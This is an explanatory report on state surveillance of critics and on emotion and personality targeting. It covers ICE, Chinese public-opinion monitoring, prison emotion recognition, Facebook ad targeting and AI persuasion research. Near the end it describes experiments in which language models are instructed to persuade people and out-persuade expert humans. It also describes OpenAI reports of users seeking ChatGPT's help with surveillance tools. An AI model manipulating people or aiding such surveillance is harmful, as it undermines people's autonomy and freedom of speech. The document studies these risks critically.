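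The case of David Streever of Rochester, New York, shows what can happen once the government has a critic's name. In January 2026, Streever sent ICE's acting director an email comparing him to a notorious Nazi. NPR's *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email* (2026) reports that agents contacted Streever five months later. *An ICE critic's email prompted a visit to the man's NY home* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that they went to his home, gave him a written warning to "discontinue" his criticism, and visited him again during a trip to New York City. In September, a federal judge found that the government's threats had probably violated Streever's right to free speech and temporarily barred it from carrying them out. Streever had the means to sue and a written warning to show the court. Someone whom agents had only questioned would have less evidence.

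Michigan Public's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026) reports that more than 30 people in Minnesota have given sworn statements about encounters with immigration agents. Agents let people observing their operations know that they had the observers' names and knew where they lived. The government denies that its agents violated the Constitution.

### Whether people say less

When a government identifies a few dozen critics, many more people may hear about it and keep quiet. Researchers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no posts to count.

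Jon Penney, who wrote the July 2026 essay with Schneier, got round this problem in 2016 by studying what people read. He compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The articles covered subjects such as car bombs and the Taliban, and he chose them from a list of terrorism-related keywords that DHS used to monitor social media. Views fell by about 20%, and their upward trend turned downwards. The comparison groups of articles did not show the same change.

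The comparison makes it less likely that the drop came from people using Wikipedia less. But page counts don't show who stopped reading or why, and some of the drop could reflect waning interest in terrorism. Penney also studied private reading on a sensitive subject, and someone who avoids an article about car bombs might still complain loudly about the government.

Elizabeth Stoycheff tested speech more directly in an experiment with 255 people, also published in 2016. She randomly chose some of them to see a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity. All of them then saw a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and said how willing they would be to comment on it or share it. The reminder made some people less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them, mainly those who considered the surveillance justified.

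Because participants were randomly assigned, the reminder probably caused the difference. However, they reported only what they would do, about one subject, immediately after reading a warning. The result also depends on splitting a fairly small sample by attitude, so it needs repeating. If it holds, the people who fall silent include those who trust the government most, and a count of protesters would miss them.

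In a later survey, published in 2017, Penney asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react if they knew the government was monitoring them. About six in ten said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online. The true share could be much lower, because people are poor at predicting their own behaviour and a question about surveillance may prompt them to say that it would bother them.

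For a study published in 2024, Daragh Murray and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, where opponents of the government have reason to fear arrest. Interviewees described censoring themselves and taking more care over whom they met and worked with. The interviews show how fear of surveillance can weaken political groups as well as individual speech, but not how common this is, because the researchers sought out people likely to have experienced it.

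None of these studies tested emotion maps or sentiment scores. Their participants reacted to the idea that someone might be watching them, and it's unclear whether an average score for their district would worry them as much as a file with their name on it. In the United States, it would also be hard to separate the effect of monitoring software from the effect of agents visiting people's homes. Freedom House, a nonprofit that rates political freedom, lowered the country's internet freedom score in 2025, partly because of federal plans for AI surveillance of social media, as Americans for Responsible Innovation notes. But that score reflects experts' judgement of conditions and doesn't measure how many people stopped posting.

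Researchers could apply Penney's method to Investigation 18 by measuring how often people criticised ICE before and after the subpoenas became public, using other political subjects as a control. To tell whether individual critics had stopped criticising it, they would have to follow the same accounts over time. This would require building a table of people who criticise ICE, which the researchers would then have to protect from a subpoena.

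## What authoritarian governments gain

David Streever could show his written warning to a federal judge. A critic in China has little hope of getting a judge's help, because the Communist Party controls the courts as well as the police. The Party had informers, files and censors long before it had sentiment analysis. The software adds to its power only if officials learn something new from it, or learn the same things far more cheaply, and can use what they learn.

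China is the best-documented case, although much of the evidence comes from tenders, university websites and companies with something to sell.

### From detection to response

In the spring of 2013, people in Chengdu used Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, to call for a demonstration on Saturday 4 May against a project to make the chemical paraxylene (PX). The city government noticed, made that Saturday and Sunday working days, and required students to be in school. Only a few hundred people came, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, give this as an example of surveillance helping a government to contain a protest. Comparing two cities can't prove that surveillance made the difference, but Chengdu probably wouldn't have changed its working days without advance warning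 of the protest.

The Chinese term for this work is *yuqing*, or public-opinion monitoring. Software collects posts and detects when a topic is growing or its tone is turning hostile. Analysts warn the officials responsible, who decide how to respond. They can delete posts, send police or, as in Chengdu, make it awkward for people to attend a protest. They can also argue back, as government accounts did in another PX dispute, insisting that the chemical was no more carcinogenic than coffee. Sometimes they give way. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, note that high-ranking officials eventually went to talk to the protesters in many anti-corruption protests.

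The central government also uses posts to watch its own local officials. Those officials control the local press and write the internal reports, so Beijing has reason to distrust both, but complaints on Weibo can reach it without going through them. In their 2017 study, Qin and colleagues compared 200 officials who were later charged with corruption with 480 similar ones who were not. Between two and seven months before the charge, those later charged appeared in an average of 3.9 posts that also mentioned corruption, compared with 0.4 for the others.

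That difference in averages makes the method look better than it is. If Beijing had investigated every official with at least one such post, it would have looked into 192 people, of whom 67 were later charged, and missed the other 133 who were charged. About 35% of those investigated would have been charged, compared with 29% of the whole sample, so this simple rule would have done little better than picking officials at random.

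The same study contains a crude emotion map of the Chinese state by rank. The researchers subtracted the negative words from the positive ones in posts that mentioned each kind of leader. Xi Jinping scored 0.88 and village Party secretaries scored −1.40. These scores can't show whether people were angriest with the officials closest to them or took more care when they wrote about Xi.

### Four languages

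Monitoring software works only in languages it can process. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinese government is developing, and in some cases already testing, sentiment analysis in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. ASPI is a think tank set up by the Australian government, and the Human Rights Foundation paid for the report.

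Chinese companies had little reason to build such tools on their own. China's Uyghurs number about 12 million, its Tibetans and Mongolians about 6 million each, and its ethnic Koreans 1.7 million, which is too few to make a large language model profitable in any of their languages. Most commercial models, including DeepSeek's, handle these groups' languages badly, so millions of people have been writing posts that the censorship software can't filter. The state is now funding tools to filter those posts.

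Much of the work takes place at the National Key Laboratory of Ethnic Language Intelligent Analysis and Security Governance, which the Ministry of Education set up at Minzu University in Beijing in 2023. Its researchers collect posts in the four languages, sort them by topic, and combine text, pictures, emoticons and video to judge the feeling behind them. On its website, the laboratory lists "internet public-opinion monitoring and sentiment-analysis technology" among its research priorities. It aims to build a single "prevention and control platform" for public opinion that would cover every step from monitoring to early warning and decisions. A second centre at the university has received state money for similar projects, such as following a topic as it moves between Tibetan and Chinese.

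The laboratory justifies this as a way to protect national stability and ethnic unity. It argues that people with ulterior motives spread false information online, that readers who don't know the truth react badly, and that this can escalate into serious incidents. ASPI takes these aims from the laboratory's own website, so it is hard to dismiss them as a hostile reading. Rumours do sometimes set off violence, and a government has good reason to hear about them early. But a platform for controlling opinion could just as easily flag a true complaint about a closed school.

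Ryan and colleagues give no accuracy figures, so it is unknown how well the tools work. The earlier evidence gives reason to doubt them, because language models did worst in languages with little digital text and classifiers wrongly detected anger in African American English. A university with many speakers of these languages might avoid some of those mistakes. Mistakes could do unusual harm in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live. Police there already used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom to investigate. Early versions wrongly classified some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow the system without question.

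The laboratory also wants to serve the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment and construction abroad, and says the same research covers both China's minority regions and Belt and Road countries. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. Chinese police can't reach many of them, but software can still read their public posts. In a 2022 white paper, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence complained that language barriers were holding back counterterrorism, intelligence and the analysis of public opinion in neighbouring countries. A researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who had earlier developed opinion analysis to support the crackdown in Xinjiang, said in 2021 that such systems would eventually supply intelligence in many languages, including Hindi, Burmese and Indonesian. These are statements of intent, and ASPI doesn't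 report a finished platform operating abroad.

### Reading detainees

Chinese police and prisons have also tried to read emotions from the body. ARTICLE 19's 2021 survey of the market covered 27 companies, which sold emotion recognition for policing, schools and driving, among other uses. Later that year, the BBC reported that a software engineer said he had installed such a system in police stations in Xinjiang. He said police tested it on Uyghurs strapped into restraint chairs, and that it produced a pie chart in which red stood for a negative or anxious state of mind. The engineer supplied photographs of five detainees but stayed anonymous, and the story depends heavily on his word. If it is accurate, the test still couldn't show whether the system worked, because almost anyone strapped to a chair in a police station would be anxious.

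The evidence from prisons is firmer, because the authorities have described some of the systems themselves. ASPI reports that Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial-recognition roll call that also flagged prisoners who seemed angry, so that a psychologist could step in. A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan said it was using DeepSeek to analyse inmates' files, conversations and behaviour, assess their psychological state in real time, and send warnings about "abnormal emotional fluctuations". Tipsoft Technology advertises software that combines a personality test with police records to score how dangerous and how vicious a prisoner is.

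A visit from a psychologist might help a prisoner who is close to despair. But Ryan and colleagues worry that prisons could punish people for feelings they haven't acted on, and prisoners have nobody outside to appeal to. The camera will also often be wrong, because most angry people don't scowl, and prisoners who learn that scowling brings a visit will presumably hide their anger.

Newer equipment measures signs that are harder for people to control. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a police technology expo in Beijing in June 2026, where exhibitors said their devices could help officers assess a suspect's mental state and even risk level. The surveillance company Tiandy showed a camera that displays the heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow of up to six people at once, after they stand in front of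 it for about ten seconds. Abnormal readings appear in yellow or red beside the person's live image. Tiandy claims the results are more than 90% accurate.

Even if that figure is right, it applies only to vital signs. A fast heartbeat can come from fear, fever or climbing stairs. Tiandy suggested putting four of the cameras in a waiting area for people about to be interrogated, where innocent people also have good reason to be afraid. It also suggested two uses that don't require guessing what a detainee feels: warning of a medical crisis, and catching officers who break the rules by leaving a detainee unattended or questioning one alone.

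### The accounts OpenAI banned

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company believed were run from China. The users used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool they called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". They said it collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, and looked above all for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had been sent to Chinese embassies, and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

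OpenAI didn't see its own models do any of the monitoring. One user had ChatGPT fix code for the tool, which mostly called an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that anyone can download. Bagdon and colleagues found that models of that size can name emotions in posts. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had deployed the tool or that the embassies had received anything, and people who write sales pitches have reason to exaggerate.

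In October, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described two more cases. One user asked for promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would search for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another asked for help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and give early warning when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling. The user never defined "high-risk", and the system wouldn't have measured emotion. Neither user asked ChatGPT to carry out the surveillance, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that a Chinese agency had used either tool.

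OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a similar request. Users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system asked for assessments of the risk to public opinion from protests, petitions and cases of school bullying. They also asked for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the users worked for.

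The same report also describes an attempt to influence public opinion. OpenAI believes that another group of users worked for a private Chinese company whose clients included provincial governments. They posed as Americans on X and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. Hardly anyone engaged with their posts.

OpenAI has an interest in publicising these cases because it competes with Chinese developers and presents itself as a builder of "democratic AI". It did, however, call its October findings a limited snapshot of individual users. It can see only people who make the effort to reach an American service that is not available in China. An agency that runs a Chinese model on its own computers would not appear in these reports.

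### Seeing a strike a day ahead

The best test of whether monitoring helps rulers by giving early warning of unrest is still the 2017 study by Qin and colleagues. They had 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013, about 95% of everything published there. For each of 545 large protests, strikes and riots that Radio Free Asia had reported, they counted posts from the same area that contained related keywords.

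On the day before a strike, people in the prefecture (a city and its surroundings) where it took place published an average of 48 posts with strike keywords, compared with 2.5 on days without a strike. The day before anti-Japan demonstrations, the average was 925 posts, compared with 4.5. As a check, the researchers also counted posts about coal mine accidents, which nobody can announce in advance, and found no increase the day before.

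They then imagined the simplest possible alarm, which goes off whenever anyone in a prefecture posts one of the keywords. From 2010 to 2012, it would have given a day's notice of 115 of 130 strikes and 42 of 43 anti-Japan demonstrations. But for strikes, it would have flagged 104,241 of 346,020 combinations of prefecture and date, or about 30%, so only about 1 alarm in 900 would have come before a strike on the list.

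An official can dismiss a false strike alarm after about a minute of reading, whereas that error rate would be disastrous in a list of suspects, as the earlier example of would-be attackers showed. The researchers read the strike posts for the 100 busiest combinations in two hours, and also found 14 strikes missing from their original list. At that speed, checking three years of strike alarms for all of China would take 2,080 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

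Their conclusion that governments can easily detect large events a day ahead is still slightly overstated. The alarm only prompts an official to look at the posts. Of 1,000 randomly chosen posts with strike keywords, 178 described a strike in progress and just five announced an upcoming one. One clear announcement may be enough, but the researchers didn't test how often a reader would recognise it in time.

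The alarm in this study counted keywords and ignored tone, so the study is about surveillance in general rather than emotion mapping. Qin and colleagues didn't test emotion scores. These might improve the alarm, since anger about unpaid wages could rise suddenly before anyone mentions a strike, but they might equally add thousands of alarms about minor complaints such as late buses.

### What the censors leave up

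A government can learn from posts only if it lets people write them. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones had disappeared. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, they report that the censors targeted posts that might bring people together to act, while even vitriolic criticism of the state and its leaders was no more likely to be removed than other posts.

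Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, reports figures from the study. When discussion of a protest or similar event surged, the share of posts deleted rose by an average of 27 percentage points above the topic's usual level. During surges about government policy, it fell by one point. During the protest surges, censors removed about 80% of posts criticising the state and about the same share of those supporting it. A censor using a map of sentiment would have distinguished between the two groups, so tone can't have guided the deletions.

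Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) re-examined this conclusion in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*. The Chinese government sometimes invites comments on its policies, and criticism it asked for may well survive censorship while other criticism doesn't. All the posts also date from before controls tightened after 2013.

If the censors did leave most anger alone, they kept a useful source of information but took a risk. The most shared posts about protests often expressed anger at the government and sympathy for the protesters. In 2017, Qin and colleagues expected Weibo to lead to more small protests but make large, threatening ones less likely. Their 2024 study found otherwise. To measure how closely two cities were connected, they counted how often people in one reposted messages from the other on subjects unrelated to protests. They then examined whether protests spread along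 those connections, allowing for how they had spread between the same cities before Weibo existed.

A protest in one city made a protest in another city more likely within the next two days. Qin and colleagues estimate that the part of this increase due to Weibo equalled 34% of the average chance of a protest. For strikes, the figure was 21%. Before Weibo, the largest wave of protests in a single week had reached cities with about 4% of China's population. They estimate that by 2013 the largest wave would have reached 6% without Weibo and nearly 15% with it. Protests spread this way even though censors had removed almost every post that told people where and when to meet. The remaining posts explained what a protest was about and how people felt about it. That seems to have been enough to spread protests, perhaps because readers came to share the anger or because they inferred that protesting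 had become safer.

This study concerns emotion more directly than the others, although it didn't score emotion. The posts that would be most useful for an emotion map also seem to be the ones that spread protest. Deleting them can backfire. *Unveiling the Dynamics of Censorship, COVID-19 Regulations, and Protest* (2023) describes how censorship of protests against China's strict pandemic rules in 2022 helped set off the "white paper" movement, which protested against the censorship itself.

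### Face recognition and later unrest

The strongest evidence that AI suppresses protest concerns facial-recognition software. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 reports of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (about 18 incidents) was followed in the next quarter by a rise in police purchases of 0.20 standard deviations (roughly 0.7 contracts).

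Unrest leads police to buy the software, so comparing places with and without it would make it look as if the software caused protests. To get round this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which police can't control. They used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations of weather that best predicted unrest, mostly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Then they tested whether the same favourable weather produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI.

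Each standard deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where police had bought cameras along with the software. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run cities buying more technology. Police forces also hired fewer officers a year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

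The estimate of a quarter is uncertain. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. Police also chose when to buy, so something else about those places may have changed at the same time. The researchers did check several possibilities, including past unrest and ambitious local leaders. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

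Beraja and colleagues suggest that the software works by identifying new faces in a crowd, following suspicious people afterwards, and frightening others into staying at home. None of this requires knowing how anyone feels. Police could use a map of anger to decide where to send the cameras, but no comparable study has tested whether that would prevent more protests than the cameras already do.

### What fear hides

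Sceptics say that rulers who frighten people can't trust a map of those people's feelings. In a hypothetical example, software reads every post correctly in two cities of 1,000 people each. In Eastport, 200 people are angry and everyone posts freely. In Westport, 500 people are angry, but three quarters of them are afraid to post, which leaves 125 angry people among the 625 who still do. The software therefore measures 20% anger in both cities.

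If Westport's government then arrests a few critics, more of the angry residents will stop posting, and the map will show anger falling. Officials might easily conclude that the arrests calmed the city and order more of them.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe used the term "dictator's dilemma" for the problem that the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can know about what they think. Timur Kuran, another economist, used a similar idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People had hidden their opinions from each other as well as from the police, and once a few spoke up, many others discovered they were not alone.

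The Chinese government adds to the distortion by posting on social media itself. Qin and colleagues estimated in 2017 that accounts linked to the government, including state media, wrote about 4% of all Weibo posts on politics and economics. Unless analysts filter out these posts, the government's map of public emotion will include its own propaganda.

The same study is the best evidence against the sceptics. People who posted about protests or accused officials of corruption went on posting about as much as other users did, and they didn't seem to use separate accounts for these posts. They generally did not appear to be afraid. But that was between 2009 and 2013, when many users were still anonymous. The government began to require real names in 2012, although companies were slow to enforce the rule, and Freedom House has ranked China lowest in the world for internet freedom since 2015.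 People may therefore write less openly now.

Rulers have other ways to find out how people feel. A protest is a more convincing sign of anger than a post because people take risks to join one, which is one reason the Chinese government tolerates some small protests. People's fear of expressing their opinions may also help explain the interest in cameras that measure heart rates, since people can delete a post more easily than they can slow their pulse. But someone who hides their opinions from the police is likely to be nervous in front of a police camera, whatever those opinions are.

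The sceptics' argument is most convincing when applied to rulers who want to understand their people. Even an inaccurate map of public emotion can frighten people into silence, which is enough for a ruler who wants only that. Such a ruler may feel safe until people stop being afraid.

### Selling the tools abroad

ASPI calls China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. Beraja and colleagues found that demand from the Chinese police helps create those exports. After winning a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, facial-recognition companies produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Many of the new products were for commercial customers. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* notes that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely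 than other countries to import surveillance technology such as facial recognition.

Some authoritarian governments use surveillance systems developed at home rather than bought from China. Russian companies worked with the state to develop Sfera, a system in Moscow's metro that lets passengers pay with their faces. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* reports that police have used Sfera to identify people who took part in earlier protests against the government. The research it describes, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), compares Sfera and the Xinjiang platform with systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel. It found some of the same weaknesses in democracies, including rules too weak to deter misuse and officials who ignored the requirement for human oversight.

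Camera systems probably help a poor dictatorship that imports them more than they help China, which already has a large police force to watch the streets. Opinion monitoring is harder to export, because it has to work in the buyer's languages and needs a supply of posts, and few governments have as much power over social media companies as China's does. But a government might not need to import it, since the code that OpenAI saw used a free model, and a collection of posts the size of the London one would cost a police force little.

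## Whether emotional targeting changes what people do

Unlike police looking for protesters, advertisers have to change what people do. An advertiser who pays for emotional targeting (choosing whom to address, when, or with what message based on their inferred emotional state) relies on three claims: that the seller can tell what mood people are in, that the seller can use this to decide who sees which advert and when, and that people respond more to that advert than they would to an ordinary one. Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence of all three. For example, a leaked sales document could show that a company offers to detect sadness without showing that sad teenagers bought more.

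### The Facebook document

The claim that Facebook let advertisers target insecure teenagers comes from a 1 May 2017 report in the newspaper The Australian about a confidential Facebook document. As quoted by Mamamia, the newspaper reported that Facebook could determine when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", and had gathered psychological insights on 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand. According to The Conversation, Facebook's sales staff apparently used the document in a pitch to one of Australia's four biggest banks.

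Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used it to target adverts. It admitted that the research had bypassed its review process. A spokesperson declined to tell Business Insider whether the company had shared the research outside Australia.

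Even if all of this is true, aggregated data can help an advertiser decide when to advertise. Business Insider quotes one of the document's findings: "Monday-Thursday is about building confidence; the weekend is for broadcasting achievements." A company selling diet products could use this map of emotions by day of the week to buy adverts aimed at teenagers on Mondays, without knowing how any particular teenager felt.

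Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy director at Facebook until the company fired her in 2017, told the US Senate that emotional targeting was "widespread" during her years there (*Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, 2025). She said the company identified teenagers in a fragile emotional state and sold advertisers access to them. For example, she testified that if a girl deleted a selfie, advertisers might see a good moment to sell her a beauty product (TechBriefly, 2025). According to Tech Policy Press, Meta (formerly Facebook) dismissed her memoir as a mix of out-of-date and false claims.

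Her written answers cite 2016 Facebook marketing research on how brands could "tap into emotions", and a patent application for inferring users' personality traits, including emotional stability, from what they write. These documents support her claim that the company wanted to make such inferences. They don't show that it sent an advert to a teenager because she was feeling low, so that claim rests on her testimony, which the company disputes. She also gives no figures on whether such adverts led to more sales than others.

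### Reading customers and staff

Shops have experimented with mood-based offers for more than a decade. *Check-out counters that check you* (Vision Systems Design, 2013) describes a Russian cosmetics chain's plan to read customers' faces at the till and combine the results with their purchase records to send them discounts.

McDonald's in Portugal later did something similar through its app. MorphCast, which supplied the software, says in *Digital Marketing* that customers let their phone's camera analyse their face. The software labelled their expression as one of six emotions or "neutral", and the app gave them a matching coupon. A sad customer might get ice cream and a happy one chicken nuggets.

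MorphCast's *Case Study* of a McDonald's promotion that matched coupons to players' facial expressions reports more than 330,000 camera requests and a completion rate of 93.53%. People were happy to play, but these numbers don't show that the matching sold any food. McDonald's could have tested this by giving half the players a random coupon and comparing how many each group used. The random coupons might well have been just as effective, since the aim, according to Ads of the World's *Mood for Mac*, was to interest young customers who were tired of the menu and get them to use the app. Customers could also pull a sad face if they wanted ice cream, or fake a hangover for a discount in the Brazilian promotion described in Gizmodo's *Burger King Giving Discounts If Facial Recognition Thinks You're Hungover*.

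Employers have more power over their staff than a restaurant has over its customers, so they can act on a mood reading much more directly. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) reports that AI can now read emotion and intent in workplace chat, although the tests described earlier suggest it will often misread both. Green (2026), in *Employee listening*, notes that such software can detect that a team's mood is falling but can't identify the cause, so a manager who wants to fix the problem still has to ask the team.

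InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta have applied for patents on systems that analyse workers' voices, gestures and expressions. A patent application doesn't mean that a company uses the system, but some lorries already carry cameras that check drivers' faces for tiredness. The psychologist Tara Behrend warns that constant observation can make workers anxious, and some may start adjusting their expressions to suit the software, which would change their behaviour without helping the employer. California has moved to bar emotion-reading tools at work (Santiago, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, 2026).

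### What happened when Facebook changed the feed

In the best-known experiment on emotion and social media, Facebook tested whether it could change how its users felt. For one week in January 2012, it altered the News Feed, the selection of friends' posts that users see, for 689,003 people. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, published the results as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

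For some users, Facebook hid between 10% and 90% of the posts that contained a positive word, with the share varying by user. For others, it hid posts that contained a negative word. For control groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in what the users wrote, using the same LIWC word lists that later gave misleading results for American counties.

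When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. The largest of these effects is about one fewer positive word in every 1,000. Users who posted that week wrote about 200 words on average, so a typical user would write one fewer positive word every five weeks.

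The Society Pages criticised the study because none of the effects exceeded 0.1% and the researchers hadn't acknowledged the role of their enormous sample. With so many people, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Kramer and colleagues had already argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale. They estimated that even the smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

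The Facebook experiment leaves some doubt about whether anyone felt different. A user whose friends all seem to be having a bad week may keep quiet about a promotion out of tact. Kramer and colleagues note that users didn't just copy their friends, since hiding negative posts also led users to write more positive words, but those indirect effects were the smallest they found. They didn't measure what people bought or how they voted. Facebook didn't choose which posts to hide based on each user's mood, so the experiment can't show whether targeting a mood works.

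Facebook didn't ask the participants for consent to the study. It relied on its general data policy, to which every user had agreed. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company didn't have to follow the federal rule on research subjects, but that its methods may not have been fully consistent with informed consent.

Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) studied the same question without altering anyone's feed. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, they used data from millions of Facebook users to show that rainfall changed the emotional content of people's posts and also affected posts by their friends in cities where it was dry. For every person the rain affected directly, it affected one or two others indirectly. Rain is not a targeted message, but the result suggests that measuring only the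 people who saw a message may miss part of its effect.

### Adverts matched to personality

The most cited evidence that psychological targeting sells products comes from three Facebook advertising campaigns, reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). The campaigns targeted personality, which is fairly stable, rather than mood, which can change within an hour.

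Facebook didn't let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used "likes", the pages and interests users had marked. From a database of users who had taken a personality test, they learned that people who liked the TV series "Stargate" tended to be introverted, while people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. They then designed adverts for a British beauty retailer, some for introverted women and others for extraverted women, and showed each kind to both audiences. The campaign reached 3.13 million people, of whom 390 bought something. Women who saw an advert that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one, although they were no more likely to click.

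The second campaign advertised a crossword app, with adverts matched to people's openness to new experiences. Matching made people 1.31 times as likely to install the app, but nearly all of the gain came from people who were less open. Among more open people, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The third campaign comes closest to testing whether targeting beats an ordinary advert. Matz and colleagues found that the likely players of a puzzle game were introverted, so they replaced the company's usual slogan about "intense action" with one that began "Phew! Hard day?" The share of people who installed the game rose from 0.32% to 0.37%. The new slogan was written for introverts, but it appeals to a mood anyone might be in, tiredness after work. Matz and colleagues say the slogan's general appeal doesn't explain the whole effect.

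In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned users to these adverts at random. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook's software selected which members of each audience saw which advert, and it favours people it predicts will respond. If it happened to show the matched adverts to keener shoppers, those adverts would sell more even without any effect from matching. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, because the software would have had to favour matched adverts in particular.

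Later work supports the general objection. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) warns that even the tools platforms offer for comparing adverts show them to different kinds of user, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the advert from that of the audience. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* reports signs that Meta's system did not distribute the study's adverts at random. This makes the figure of 1.54 less secure than one from an ordinary randomised trial, though it doesn't show that Matz and colleagues were wrong.

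### Political messages

Researchers have tested political microtargeting (tailoring messages to small groups or individuals) more often than emotional targeting. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, researchers used a language model to estimate which real political adverts from Facebook in Britain would appeal to people open to new experiences. Participants found the adverts that matched their personality more persuasive, even when a pop-up warned them that someone might be targeting them. This study also tested targeting by personality rather than emotion, and people may find an advert persuasive without changing their vote.

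In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) studied real votes in the 2016 US presidential election. Thousands of volunteers installed software that recorded every advert they saw in the last six weeks of the campaign. The researchers identified 59,771 adverts likely to discourage voting. Some came from Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had posed as an African American group and told people to boycott the election. The adverts went disproportionately to non-white voters in majority non-white counties in closely contested states.

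Kim and colleagues then looked up who had voted. They weighted the people who hadn't seen such adverts to resemble those who had on 35 characteristics, and found that turnout was about 1.9 percentage points lower among people who had seen them. That would be a large effect for an advert, if the adverts caused it. But the advertisers chose their audience, and may have picked out people who were already thinking of not voting. Weighting can correct for this only as far as the 35 characteristics capture that inclination.

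Language models can now tailor a whole conversation to each person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some models received the participant's original opinion and the reasons for it, and some were trained with further details such as age, sex and party.

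This personal information increased the effect by an average of only 0.43 points, and no method of using it added more than one point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. So most of the models' persuasiveness came from what they could say to anybody, which supports Simon and Altay's doubts about tailored falsehoods. However, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell the models how participants were feeling, and mood may matter more when people choose an ice cream than when they judge a pension policy.

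### Chatbots that persuade and sell

The sceptics' broader claim, that persuasion by AI has small effects, has held up less well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four newer experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared language models with expert human persuaders. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

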